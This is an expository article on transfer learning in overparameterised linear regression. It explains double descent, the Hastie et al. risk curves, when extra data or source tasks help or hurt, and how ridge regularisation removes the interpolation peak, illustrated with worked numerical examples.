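# Transfer learning in overparameterised linear regression: double descent, the Hastie et al. risk curves, and when a source task helps

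## Linear regression with more parameters than data, and what transfer means

Linear regression predicts a number from a list of measurements, called features, by multiplying each feature by a coefficient and adding up the results. Transfer learning uses data or a trained model from one task, the source task, to improve predictions on another, the target task. People combine the two when they have few target examples. For example, a geneticist might have activity readings for thousands of genes from only a hundred patients with a rare disease, and the same readings from several hundred patients with a related, more common disease. The rare-disease model then has far more coefficients than patients, and the geneticist needs to know whether the other patients' data will improve its predictions or make them worse.

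A model with more learned parameters than training examples is overparameterised. Such a model can usually fit every training example exactly, including the noise, and statisticians long took that as a sign that it would predict badly. Neural networks, however, can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well. According to *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk, 2021), nobody had a good explanation of this behaviour, even for linear regression, until 2019. That year, *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gave the prediction error of an overparameterised linear model as an explicit function of the number of parameters per example. Most of the theory of transfer between linear models builds on such calculations. They are also relevant to neural networks, some of which behave almost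 linearly in training.

### Many exact fits

The model is y = xᵀβ + ε, where x is a vector of p features, β is the vector of p unknown true coefficients, and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The n training inputs form the rows of a matrix X, and the n outputs form a vector y. Least squares minimises the total squared error ‖y − Xb‖² over coefficient vectors b.

With fewer features than examples, and no redundant features, exactly one vector does this, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. With more features than examples, XᵀX has no inverse, so the formula no longer applies. The system Xb = y now has n equations in p unknowns. If the rows of X are linearly independent, it has infinitely many solutions whatever the outputs are, even if they are random numbers. Adding any vector v for which Xv = 0 to one solution gives another solution. These vectors v make up the null space of X, which has p − n dimensions.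 Fitting every training example exactly is called interpolation.

Suppose a linear regression has two features and a single training example, x = (1, 2) with y = 5. The coefficient vectors (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit it exactly, but on a new input (2, −1) they predict 10, 5 and 0. The training example doesn't determine which vector is right, so choosing one requires some other criterion or information.

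The usual choice is the minimum-norm interpolator, Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, which is the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean length. In the tiny case it is (1, 2), whose length is about 2.24, against 3.16 for (3, 1) and 5 for (5, 0). Ridge regression instead minimises (1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖², where λ > 0 controls the penalty on long coefficient vectors. Its solution, (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy, exists for any p but does not quite fit the data. With λ = 1, the tiny case gives about (0.83, 1.67), which predicts 4.17 for the training example instead of 5. As λ shrinks to zero, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm interpolator, which is therefore also called "ridgeless" least squares.

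Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure behind most machine learning, reaches this interpolator without a penalty if it starts at zero. Each step replaces b by b + tXᵀ(y − Xb), where t is a small step size. The correction Xᵀ(y − Xb) is a sum of the training inputs weighted by the current errors, so a run that starts at zero stays in the row space of X, the set of all weighted sums of the training inputs. In the tiny case with t = 0.1, b moves from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), and on towards (1, 2), always along the direction of the one training input.

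If t is at most one over the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, the run converges to an exact fit. The row space contains only one exact fit, because any two differ by a vector in the null space, which is perpendicular to every training input. If both fits lay in the row space, their difference would too, so it would be perpendicular to itself and therefore zero. Every other exact fit is this one plus a nonzero vector perpendicular to it, so by Pythagoras it is longer. Hastie and colleagues state the result as a proposition for ordinary gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, had made essentially the same argument for stochastic gradient descent, which updates on a few examples at a time.

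The minimum-norm solution predicts exactly 0 for the input (2, −1) because that input is perpendicular to the only training input. The training example gives no information about the coefficient vector's component in that direction, so the solution sets it to zero by default. Much of the benefit a source task can offer an overparameterised target model is a better estimate than zero in the directions that the target data miss.

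### Risk, bias and variance

The risk of an estimate β̂ is its expected squared prediction error on a new input x₀, measured against the noise-free value x₀ᵀβ. When the features are isotropic, meaning uncorrelated and of equal variance (here 1), the risk is the expected squared distance ‖β̂ − β‖². A model that always predicts zero then has risk ‖β‖², called the null risk. A method with higher risk than this predicts worse than one that ignores the data.

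For fixed training inputs, the risk is the sum of a bias and a variance, which can be defined by redrawing the noise many times and fitting a model each time. The bias (strictly, the squared bias) is the risk of the average fit, and the variance is how much the individual fits scatter around that average. For the minimum-norm interpolator, the average fit is the projection of the true coefficients β onto the row space of X, which is the span of the training inputs, so the bias comes from the part of β outside that span. Hastie et al. write it as βᵀΠΣΠβ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and Π projects onto the null space of X. With fewer features than examples, the null space normally contains only zero, so the bias vanishes and the risk is all variance. The variance is (σ²/n)·Tr(Σ̂⁺Σ), where Σ̂ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs and the plus sign marks a pseudoinverse,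 an inverse that skips directions in which the data do not vary. It becomes large when the training inputs vary only slightly in some direction, because matching the noise there takes huge coefficients.

The older belief about exact fitting grew out of this split. A model with too few parameters misses real structure, one with too many fits noise, and the best model lies between them, at the bottom of a U-shaped error curve. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote a textbook's statement that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly", a view they describe as still widely accepted. They then show that the error can fall again once a model has more than enough parameters to fit the data exactly, and they call the full curve double descent.

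Zhang and colleagues had already found a counterexample in a setting close to linear regression. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, they solved the equations for an exact fit with no penalty and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing cut the error to 0.6%, and adding a penalty improved neither result. The short length of the solution alone does not explain this success, because preprocessing increased the length from about 220 to 390 while halving the error.

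Statisticians did not run into the second descent sooner partly because they seldom fitted unpenalised models with more parameters than data. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, gives another reason. Much of the classical theory measured error at the training inputs themselves, with only the noise drawn afresh. All interpolators are equally good by that measure, because each one reproduces the old noisy output and the new output carries independent noise. The expected squared gap is 2σ² however many parameters the model has, so no second descent can appear. Curth checked this with 100 examples and a growing number of features, of which 50 mattered, and the second descent appeared only in the error on new inputs. The textbook intuition was therefore sound for error at the training inputs, but it can fail when applied to error on new ones.

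### Source task and target task

The source task has n_S examples and true coefficients β_S. The target task has n_T examples, usually fewer, and true coefficients β_T. Only the risk on the target task matters.

The tasks can differ in two ways. Under model shift, the true coefficients differ by the vector δ = β_S − β_T. For example, a gene that raises the outcome in one disease might have no effect in the other. Under covariate shift, the coefficients agree but the inputs have different distributions, as when one group of patients is older and its gene readings vary in a different pattern. Real pairs of tasks may show both. Two ratios measure how hard the problem is: the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = ‖β_T‖²/σ², and the shift-to-signal ratio, SSR = ‖δ‖²/‖β_T‖². Transfer is positive when using the source gives a lower target risk than using the target data alone, and negative when it gives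 a higher one.

Researchers have analysed five ways of making the transfer:

- Copying, which Dar and Baraniuk (2020), in *Double Double Descent*, study, takes some of the source model's coefficients over unchanged, freezes them, and fits the rest to the target data.
- A distance penalty leaves every coefficient free but charges for straying from the source model β̂_S, so that in the simplest version of the method in Dar, LeJeune and Baraniuk (2021), *The Common Intuition to Transfer Learning Can Win or Lose*, the target model minimises ‖y_T − X_T b‖² + n_T α‖b − β̂_S‖², with α setting the strength of the pull.
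- Pooling puts all n_S + n_T examples into one regression, and Song, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning*, take the shortest vector that fits them all.
- Fine-tuning, in the form given by Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, picks the exact fit to the target data that lies closest to the source model.
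- With several pretrained models to hand, Boharon and Dar (2026), in *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models*, combine them by adding one distance penalty for each.

In *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use a method closely related to pooling for targets that are not overparameterised (n_T > p), fitting one shared coefficient vector to both tasks.

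Pooling needs the source data, or at least the summaries X_SᵀX_S and X_Sᵀy_S. Song and colleagues point out that hospitals could share these summaries even if they are not allowed to share patient records. The other four methods need only fitted models.

The gradient descent argument also applies to fine-tuning, except that the run starts at β̂_S instead of zero. It still moves only in directions spanned by the target inputs, so it ends at the exact fit nearest to β̂_S. In the tiny case, a source model of (2, 1) predicts 4 for the training example, where the answer is 5. Fine-tuning moves the model to (2.2, 1.4), which fits. On the perpendicular input (2, −1), both models predict 3.

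### A worked example in several notations

The methods can be compared on an example with p = 600 isotropic features, n_S = 300 source examples and n_T = 100 target examples, with noise variance 1 in both tasks and ‖β_T‖² = 5. Song and colleagues use these three sizes in some simulations. The SNR and the null risk are both 5. The parameter ratio γ, the number of parameters per example, is 6 for the target data, 2 for the source data and 1.5 for the two together, so an exact fit exists in all three cases.

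The row space of the target data has 100 of the 600 dimensions, so on average it captures a sixth of ‖β_T‖². With the target data alone, the other five sixths, about 4.17, is bias, and noise adds further error.

The example comes in two versions. In one there is no model shift, so the source data are just 300 more examples of the target task. In the other the SSR is 0.1, so ‖δ‖² = 0.5. This shift is mild, since using the exact β_S on the target task would give a risk of 0.5, a tenth of the null risk. But the source provides only 300 noisy examples for 600 unknown coefficients, so a model fitted to them will have a much higher risk on the target task than β_S would.

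The papers write all this in different symbols, and they disagree on whether the noise in a new output counts as error.

| Paper | Features | Source examples | Target examples | Source, target coefficients | Test error includes σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | p | n₁ | n₂ | β⁽¹⁾, β⁽²⁾ | no |
| Song and colleagues | p | n₁ | n₂ | β⁽¹⁾, β⁽²⁾ | no |
| Kim and colleagues | p | n_q | n₀ | β⁽q⁾, β⁽⁰⁾ | no |
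| Dar and Baraniuk | d | ñ | n | θ, β | yes |
| Dar and colleagues | d | ñ | n | θ, β | yes |
| Boharon and Dar | d | ñ_j | n | θ_j, β | yes |

Some symbols are easy to misread. In Dar and Baraniuk, p is the number of free coefficients in the target model, not the number of features. The three papers that write θ for the source coefficients also describe model shift as random noise added to β, possibly after a linear transformation, but they scale that noise differently. The two later papers divide the noise parameter σ_η² by the number of features, and the 2020 paper does not. In the worked example, with no transformation, an SSR of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a σ_η² of 0.5 in the later papers and about 0.0008 in the 2020 paper.

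Converting the errors is easier, because subtracting σ² from a test error that includes the noise gives the risk. In the worked example σ² = 1, so a model that always predicts zero has a test error of 6 and a risk of 5. Methods rank in the same order on both measures, but percentage improvements differ. A method that cuts the risk from 4 to 2 reduces it by 50%, but reduces the test error from 5 to 3, or by 40%.

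## Double descent and the Hastie risk curve for uncorrelated features, 2018 to 2019

In the worked example, noise in the 100 target examples adds error on top of a bias of about 4.17. This added error is largest when the number of parameters p is close to the number of examples n. The point p = n is the interpolation threshold, where an exact fit first becomes possible. In 2018 machine learning researchers began to report a peak in test error there, mostly in models more complicated than linear regression, but the linear case explains where the peak comes from.

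### The peak at the interpolation threshold

Belkin and colleagues got one of their clearest curves from a model that is linear in its coefficients. They passed 10,000 MNIST digits through random Fourier features, which are fixed wave-like functions of the image with random frequencies, and fitted only the coefficients on those features. As they added features, the test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, one per image, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell again, below its earlier minimum. A kernel machine, which corresponds to infinitely many features, did better than the models with finitely many.

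Neural networks with one hidden layer gave a similar curve. With 4,000 images and ten classes, it peaked near 40,000 parameters, because the network had to match ten outputs for each image. Random forests also gave a similar curve, but that evidence is weaker because the horizontal axis counts the leaves per tree up to the threshold and the number of trees beyond it.

Belkin and colleagues proposed an explanation based on the length of the coefficient vector. With more features, more coefficient vectors fit the data exactly, so the shortest of them can be shorter, and in their models a shorter vector means a smoother function. When they fitted the same ten data points with 4,000 random features instead of 40, the vector's length (rescaled for the number of features) fell from about 695 to 159.

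Physicists found the peak in deep networks at about the same time. Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, compared a network that can only just fit its data to grains packed so tightly that they must touch. As they enlarged the network, the test error fell, rose to a sharp cusp at the transition, and then fell slowly towards a plateau. The cusp disappeared when they stopped training early. In these networks the transition was not at exactly one parameter per example, and its position depended on the data.

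The peak was known in linear models before 2018. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace it to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues plotted the error of classifiers trained by minimum-norm regression against the number of examples. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved, for certain settings, that this error falls as soon as n moves away from p in either direction. In 2000 Duin published error curves on real data, plotted against the number of features, that look much like those from 2018. Belkin and colleagues added the name and the evidence that the same shape appears in very different kinds of model.

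*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) gave the fullest early account of the mechanism. It analyses gradient descent on a linear model by splitting the coefficients into directions given by the eigenvectors of XᵀX. The model learns each direction at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue λ. As it learns, the distance from the true coefficient shrinks, while the fitted noise grows towards σ²/λ. Where λ is zero, the model keeps its starting values, and Advani and Saxe call these directions the frozen subspace. The large errors come from directions where λ is positive but tiny. When the number of examples n equals the number of parameters p, some eigenvalues lie arbitrarily close to zero. When n is much larger or much smaller than p, there is a gap between zero and the smallest positive eigenvalue.

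This also explains the effect of early stopping. The directions that pick up the most noise are the slowest to learn, so stopping early leaves them barely fitted. Advani and Saxe calculated that, at an SNR of 5, gradient descent stopped at the best time comes within 3% of the best possible ridge regression.

Two groups then worked out the risk of the fully trained model at the same time. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived an exact formula for Gaussian features that holds for any n and p. Hastie and colleagues derived the limit for large n and p without assuming Gaussian features. They describe their analysis of isotropic features as a straightforward use of standard random matrix theory. Their larger contribution was to extend it to correlated features, to models that lack some of the relevant features, and to features from a random neural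 network. The isotropic formula has still become a standard reference. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) starts from its Gaussian version, which it calls a "well-known theorem", before moving on to more realistic features.

### The formula

Hastie and colleagues assume that the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their distribution does not have very heavy tails (a moment of order slightly above four must be finite). They let n and p grow together so that p/n approaches a fixed γ, and they keep the squared length of the true coefficients at ‖β‖² = r². The risk of the minimum-norm solution then converges to

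- σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1,
- r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1.

Below the threshold, the formula gives the risk of ordinary least squares, which is all variance and was already known to random matrix theorists. Above the threshold, the first term is the bias and the second is the variance. The risk grows without limit as γ approaches 1 from either side because the variance does. The convergence holds with probability one over the training inputs, so the formula describes a single large dataset as well as an average over many.

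The limit is already accurate at the size of the worked example. For the 100 target examples, it gives a risk of 4.167 + 0.200, or about 4.37, which any transfer method has to beat. The exact formula of Belkin, Hsu and Xu, with the irreducible noise subtracted, has n/(p − n − 1) in place of 1/(γ − 1) = n/(p − n) and also gives 4.37. The two differ more near the threshold. At n = 500 the limit is 5.83 and the exact value is 5.88.

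### Why the bias rises with more parameters

The bias comes from the part of β outside the row space of X. To find the expected bias, Hastie and colleagues use a symmetry of Gaussian features. For any rotation U, the matrix XU has the same distribution as X, so the row space is equally likely to point in any direction. The expected bias therefore depends on β only through its length r.

That makes it possible to pick convenient directions. Let P be the projection onto the row space. If β has length r and points along coordinate axis i, the squared length of the part inside the row space is r²Pᵢᵢ, where Pᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of P. Averaging over all p axes gives r² times the trace of P, divided by p. The trace of a projection equals the dimension of the space it projects onto, here n. On average, then, the data capture r²n/p of the signal and miss

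r²(1 − n/p) = r²(1 − 1/γ).

The rotation argument fails for non-Gaussian features, so Hastie and colleagues derive the same limit using a random matrix theorem that Rubio and Mestre published in 2011.

The bias grows with p because n examples span a smaller share of the space. The length r stays fixed in this model, so adding features spreads the same signal over more coefficients. Any benefit from more parameters has to come from lower variance.

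### Why the variance falls

The minimum-norm solution is linear in the outputs, so the noise adds an error equal to the shortest vector b with Xb = ε. This error is the sum of one vector per example. The vector for example i is the shortest one that produces εᵢ on that example and zero on the others. It must be perpendicular to the other inputs, so it lies along uᵢ, the part of the input xᵢ that is perpendicular to them, and its squared length is εᵢ²/‖uᵢ‖². The noise terms are independent with mean zero, so the cross terms average to zero and the variance is σ² times the sum of 1/‖uᵢ‖² over the n examples.

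The other n − 1 inputs span n − 1 dimensions, which leaves p − n + 1 for uᵢ. With Gaussian features, ‖uᵢ‖² is a sum of that many squared standard normal variables, and the mean of its reciprocal is 1/(p − n − 1), as long as p is at least n + 2. The variance is then

σ²n/(p − n − 1),

which tends to σ²/(γ − 1). Belkin, Hsu and Xu get the same result from the matrix (XXᵀ)⁻¹, whose diagonal entries are these reciprocals.

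In the worked example, the part of each target input that is perpendicular to the other 99 lies in 501 dimensions and has a squared length of about 501. Fitting one unit of noise therefore takes only a small change in the coefficients, and the 100 examples together contribute a variance of 0.20. When p = n, the perpendicular part lies in a single dimension and is often very short, so fitting the noise requires very large coefficients, and the expected variance is infinite. Each extra parameter beyond the threshold adds a dimension to the perpendicular part of every input, and the variance falls.

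Below the threshold, the same argument works with the roles of features and examples exchanged. The error in coefficient j depends on the size of the part of column j of X that is perpendicular to the other columns, and that part has n − p + 1 dimensions. Summing over the p coefficients gives σ²p/(n − p − 1), which tends to σ²γ/(1 − γ). Hastie and colleagues use the same exchange for general features. For γ < 1, they compute the average reciprocal eigenvalue of a random covariance matrix from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the distribution of the eigenvalues. They then transpose X to cover γ > 1.

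They also explain the falling variance through the length of the solution. With more columns in X, the fit can spread the same prediction over more coefficients. For example, if x = (1, 2) and y = 5, a fit using only the first feature has a coefficient of 5. With both features, the shortest solution has length 2.24, and adding a third feature with value 2 reduces this to 1.67. In the limit, the squared length of the solution is r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1), which decreases steadily as γ grows above the threshold. For the target data of the worked example, the squared length is 1.03, compared with 5 for the true coefficients.

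The solution has such a small norm because interpolation acts like a penalty. Han and Xu (2026), in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators*, proved that the interpolator behaves like a ridge estimator in a simpler problem, in which a statistician observes each coefficient directly with some noise. The ridge penalty in that problem is positive even though the original regression had none. For isotropic features the penalty equals γ − 1, which multiplies each observed coefficient by 1/γ. The target model in the worked example has a penalty of 5, so it shrinks the coefficients to a sixth of their true size on average. A model with more parameters per example is therefore more strongly regularised.

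### When interpolating beats predicting zero

Compared with always predicting zero, the interpolator above the threshold reduces risk by r²/γ, the part of the signal that its data capture, but adds σ²/(γ − 1) by fitting noise. It therefore beats this null model when γ/(γ − 1) < SNR. Since γ/(γ − 1) is always above 1, this can happen only if the SNR is above 1.

If the SNR is 1 or less, the interpolator's risk is higher than the null risk (the risk of always predicting zero) at every γ above 1. There is still a second descent, because the interpolator's risk falls toward the null risk as parameters are added.

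If the SNR is above 1, the interpolator beats the null model once γ exceeds SNR/(SNR − 1). The risk keeps falling to a local minimum at

γ = √SNR/(√SNR − 1),

then rises again towards the null risk, because the bias now grows faster than the variance shrinks. Substituting this γ into the formula gives a minimum risk of σ²(2√SNR − 1). In the worked example, where the SNR is 5, the interpolator beats the null risk of 5 when γ is above 1.25, and its best risk is 3.47, at γ = 1.81. The target data have γ = 6, well past the minimum, and 95% of their risk is bias.

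Even this best value is 69% of the null risk. Below the threshold, the risk of ordinary least squares is lower than the null risk when γ < SNR/(SNR + 1) and goes to zero as γ does, so the global minimum of the curve lies below the threshold for every SNR. This differs from the MNIST experiments, where the largest models did best. Correlated features, or relevant features missing from the model, can move the minimum above the threshold.

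### More data can raise the risk

Most discussions of double descent hold the data fixed and add parameters, but in a transfer problem the features are usually fixed and the question is whether to add examples. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, studied double descent with p fixed and n growing. The risk first falls, then rises until n reaches p, and then falls again. Adding examples can therefore make an overparameterised model worse even when every new example comes from the target task.

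For the worked example, the formula gives the following values as n changes.

| Examples n | γ = p/n | Bias | Variance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.00 | 4.17 | 0.20 | 4.37 |
| 300 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 3.50 |
| 332 | 1.81 | 2.23 | 1.24 | 3.47 |
| 400 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 3.67 |
| 500 | 1.20 | 0.83 | 5.00 | 5.83 |
| 600 | 1.00 | 0 | unbounded | unbounded |
| 700 | 0.86 | 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
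| 800 | 0.75 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1,200 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the overparameterised regime, the risk reaches its minimum of 3.47 at n = p(1 − 1/√SNR), or about 332 examples. With more examples the risk rises, passes the null risk at 480, and falls back to 3.47 only at about 773. Someone with 332 examples would therefore need more than twice as many before unpenalised least squares did better.

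The risk turns from falling to rising when one more example adds more variance than it removes bias. Each example lowers the bias by r²/p, here 0.0083, however many there already are. It raises the variance by about σ²p/(p − n)², which is 0.0024 at n = 100, 0.0083 at n = 332 and 0.06 at n = 500. The new example's own noise adds about σ²/(p − n) of this. The new example also takes one dimension away from the component of each earlier example orthogonal to the others, so the noise in the earlier examples takes larger coefficients to fit, which adds about σ²n/(p − n)² in total. If the SNR is 1 or less, even the first example adds at least as much variance as it removes bias, and every later one up to the threshold raises the risk.

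Nakkiran attributes the harm from an extra example to the position of its input. Near the threshold, the earlier inputs already span almost the whole space, so only a small component of a new input lies outside their span. The data matrix gains a dimension, but the data vary little along it. In a simplified case with p − 1 perpendicular inputs, each of length p, Nakkiran finds that adding one random input cuts the smallest singular value of X, which measures how much the inputs vary in the direction where they vary least, from p to less than a constant.

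To test the formula, Nakkiran simulated 1,000 Gaussian features with an SNR of 100 and averaged the test error over 50 trials. The results closely matched the formula. At that SNR the formula puts the minimum at 900 examples, so more data hurt only between 900 examples and the threshold at 1,000. The harmful range is much wider when the data are noisier, and in the worked example it covers 45% of the distance from zero examples to the threshold.

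Nakkiran reports a smaller bias and a larger variance than those in the table, because Nakkiran averages the fit over training inputs as well as noise. For 100 examples, the bias with this averaging is 3.47 and the variance is 0.89. The total is 4.37, the same as in the table.

The average risk over many datasets could hide large differences between them. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) addresses this by deriving how the risk fluctuates around its limit. This result can be used to build confidence intervals for the risk at two sample sizes and, under certain assumptions, to confirm that the larger sample gives a higher risk.

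The estimator causes the peak, since the extra data do contain information. With 500 examples, discarding 168 at random lowers the expected risk from 5.83 to 3.47. A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak without discarding anything. But methods that fit the data exactly, with no penalty, still have the peak, which matters once source data are added. When the two tasks in the worked example have identical coefficients, the 300 source examples alone give a target risk of 3.50, much lower than the 4.37 from the 100 target examples. Fitting all 400 together gives 3.67, so adding the target data to the source data makes the prediction slightly worse.

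## When extra parameters help: correlated features, missing features and ridge, 2019 to 2022

Real data differ from the isotropic model in two ways that can move the lowest point of the risk curve past the interpolation threshold. Features are usually correlated, as with the expression levels of genes in the same biological process, and a study rarely measures everything that affects the outcome. Hastie and colleagues derived the risk in both cases.

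### A risk formula for correlated features

Correlated features vary more in some directions than in others. The eigenvectors v₁, …, v_p of the covariance matrix Σ give uncorrelated combinations of the features, and the eigenvalue sᵢ is the variance of the inputs along vᵢ. A direction is strong if its eigenvalue is large and weak if it is small. Errors in strong directions matter more because new inputs vary more there. The risk is (β̂ − β)ᵀΣ(β̂ − β), and the null risk is βᵀΣβ.

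Hastie and colleagues describe the problem by two distributions over the p eigenvalues of the feature covariance. H weights the eigenvalues equally, and G weights each one by the share of ‖β‖² along its eigenvector. If β points mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, G gives those eigenvalues more weight than H does. If β has no particular relation to the covariance, G and H coincide.

Above the threshold, the formula starts from a positive number c₀ that solves

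E_H[1/(1 + c₀γs)] = 1 − 1/γ,

where E_H is the average over the eigenvalues s in H. The predicted risk is then

- variance = σ²Q,
- bias = ‖β‖²(1 + Q) · E_G[s/(1 + c₀γs)²],

with Q = c₀γ · E_H[s²/(1 + c₀γs)²] / E_H[s/(1 + c₀γs)²]. (The general variance formula in the paper lacks the factor c₀, but the special case it gives for hidden factors has it.) If all eigenvalues are 1, then Q = c₀γ = 1/(γ − 1), and the isotropic formula comes back.

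The result holds for inputs of the form Σ^{1/2}z, where z has independent entries, as long as the eigenvalues of Σ stay bounded and away from zero and p/n stays away from 1. It applies at finite n and p, with an error of at most a constant times n^(−1/7), though Hastie and colleagues expect the true error to be nearer n^(−1/2). An early version of their paper covered only coefficients pointing in a random direction. Wu and Xu (2020) then extended the result to coefficients that line up with the covariance, in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*.

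The substitution τ = 1/(c₀γ) makes the formulas easier to read. The equation for c₀ becomes

Σ wᵢ = n, where wᵢ = sᵢ/(sᵢ + τ).

Han and Xu use this equation to define the implicit ridge penalty of the interpolator, which equals γ − 1 for isotropic features. Each wᵢ is the fraction of the true coefficient along vᵢ that the interpolator recovers on average. These fractions add up to n, so 100 examples buy 100 units of recovery, and the strong directions take the largest shares. If D is the sum of the squares wᵢ², and βᵢ is the component of β along vᵢ, the formulas become

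- variance = σ²D/(n − D),
- bias = n/(n − D) · Σ sᵢβᵢ²(1 − wᵢ)².

The variance is small when the interpolator spreads its total weight of n thinly over many weak directions, because the squared weights wᵢ² are then tiny. Near the threshold, every wᵢ is close to 1, so D is close to n and the variance becomes very large.

Suppose 20 of the 600 directions in the worked example have variance 50, the other 580 have variance 1, and β is scaled so that the null risk is still 5. With the 100 target examples, τ is about 6.06. The interpolator recovers 89% of a coefficient in a strong direction and 14% in a weak one, so its risk depends heavily on whether the signal is in the strong or weak directions.

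| Features and signal | Bias | Variance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic features | 4.17 | 0.20 | 4.37 |
| 20 strong directions, all signal in them | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 20 strong directions, equal coefficients in all 600 | 1.92 | 0.38 | 2.30 |
| 20 strong directions, all signal in the 580 weak ones | 5.08 | 0.38 | 5.46 |

In the last row, the interpolator does worse than predicting zero. It misses 3.68 of the signal, and the missed part acts like noise in the fit, so the factor n/(n − D) raises this to 5.08.

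### Missing features

Hastie and colleagues also consider a model in which the outcome depends on features that nobody measured. Let r² be the total signal and κ the fraction of it that the p measured features carry. If all features are independent with variance 1, the missing part has two effects. It adds r²(1 − κ) to the risk directly, because no model of the measured features can predict it. It also acts as extra noise in the training outputs, raising the noise variance from σ² to σ² + r²(1 − κ). The risk tends to

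- r²(1 − κ) + (σ² + r²(1 − κ)) · γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1,
- r²(1 − κ) + r²κ(1 − 1/γ) + (σ² + r²(1 − κ))/(γ − 1) when γ > 1.

The number of missing features does not matter, only how much signal they hold.

Adding features raises κ and shrinks the extra noise, so more parameters can now reduce both the missing signal and the variance. Hastie and colleagues illustrate this by letting the missing fraction fall as 1 − κ = (1 + γ)^(−a). With a = 2, r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the lowest risk below the threshold is 4.59, at γ of about 0.22. Above the threshold, the risk falls to 4.09 near γ = 2.8, the lowest point of the whole curve, then rises to 4.40 at γ = 6 because the data cover a shrinking share of the directions.

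The best model always lies above the threshold if the SNR is above 1 and a is at most 1 + 1/SNR, which is 1.2 here. In that case no model below the threshold beats the null risk. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the best model also lies above the threshold when a = 2. If the SNR is 1 or less, the interpolator never beats the null risk, however quickly new features capture the signal.

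### Hidden factors

In the model with missing features, the risk still rises eventually, but it can keep falling in a model where every new feature carries information about the same few causes. Hastie and colleagues suppose that d hidden factors drive both the outcome and the features. For example, 20 biological processes might determine how a disease develops, while each gene reading is a mixture of those processes plus its own measurement noise.

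In their version, each feature has noise of variance 1 and a contribution from the factors that also has variance 1. The covariance matrix then has d strong directions, with eigenvalue 1 + p/d, and p − d weak ones, with eigenvalue 1. The coefficient vector lies entirely in the strong directions. The factors can't be recovered exactly from the features, so part of their effect remains unpredictable, but this part shrinks as p grows.

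The formula gives the following errors for 100 examples, 20 hidden factors, a signal of 5 and a noise variance of 1. These errors exclude the noise in the outcome itself.

| Features p | γ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 2.23 |
| 600 | 6 | 0.74 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.46 |
| 6,000 | 60 | 0.40 |

As p grows without limit, the error approaches 0.36. Averaging over more features cancels more of their measurement noise, so the fit comes closer to a regression on the factors themselves. Hastie and colleagues simulated the model with 20 factors and up to 400 examples, and the results matched the formula.

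Some effect of the feature noise remains. The matrix XXᵀ, which determines the interpolator, becomes proportional to FFᵀ + d·I, where F contains the factor values for the n examples. The fit is therefore a ridge regression on the factors with an implicit total penalty of d. Hastie and colleagues trace the idea that input noise acts as a ridge penalty to papers by Webb in 1994 and Bishop in 1995.

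### Tuned ridge regression

An explicit ridge penalty λ adds to this implicit one. In the formula of Wu and Xu, the penalty changes only the equation for τ, which becomes

τ(1 − (1/n)Σ wᵢ) = λ.

The bias and variance keep the form given above. A larger λ means a larger τ and more shrinkage in every direction.

For isotropic features, Hastie and colleagues show that the best penalty is λ* = σ²γ/r², which is γ divided by the SNR. The risk is then σ²γ·m, where m is the average of 1/(μ + λ*) over the eigenvalues μ of XᵀX/n. Written out, it is

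½[A + √(A² + 4σ²r²)], with A = r²(1 − 1/γ) − σ².

This one expression holds on both sides of the threshold and has no peak. In the worked example it gives the following.

| Examples n | Best penalty λ* | Unpenalised risk | Tuned ridge risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.20 | 4.37 | 4.32 |
| 300 | 0.40 | 3.50 | 3.11 |
| 400 | 0.30 | 3.67 | 2.59 |
| 500 | 0.24 | 5.83 | 2.15 |
| 600 | 0.20 | unbounded | 1.79 |
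| 800 | 0.15 | 3.00 | 1.27 |
| 1,200 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

With optimally tuned ridge, more data no longer raises the risk. When the source and target tasks are identical, adding the 100 target examples to the 300 source examples lowers the ridge risk from 3.11 to 2.59, whereas it made the unpenalised fit worse. Wu and Xu prove that the risk also falls steadily with more data when the features are correlated, provided the coefficients are random and equally large on average in all directions. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) also shows that the optimally tuned risk does not rise with more data.

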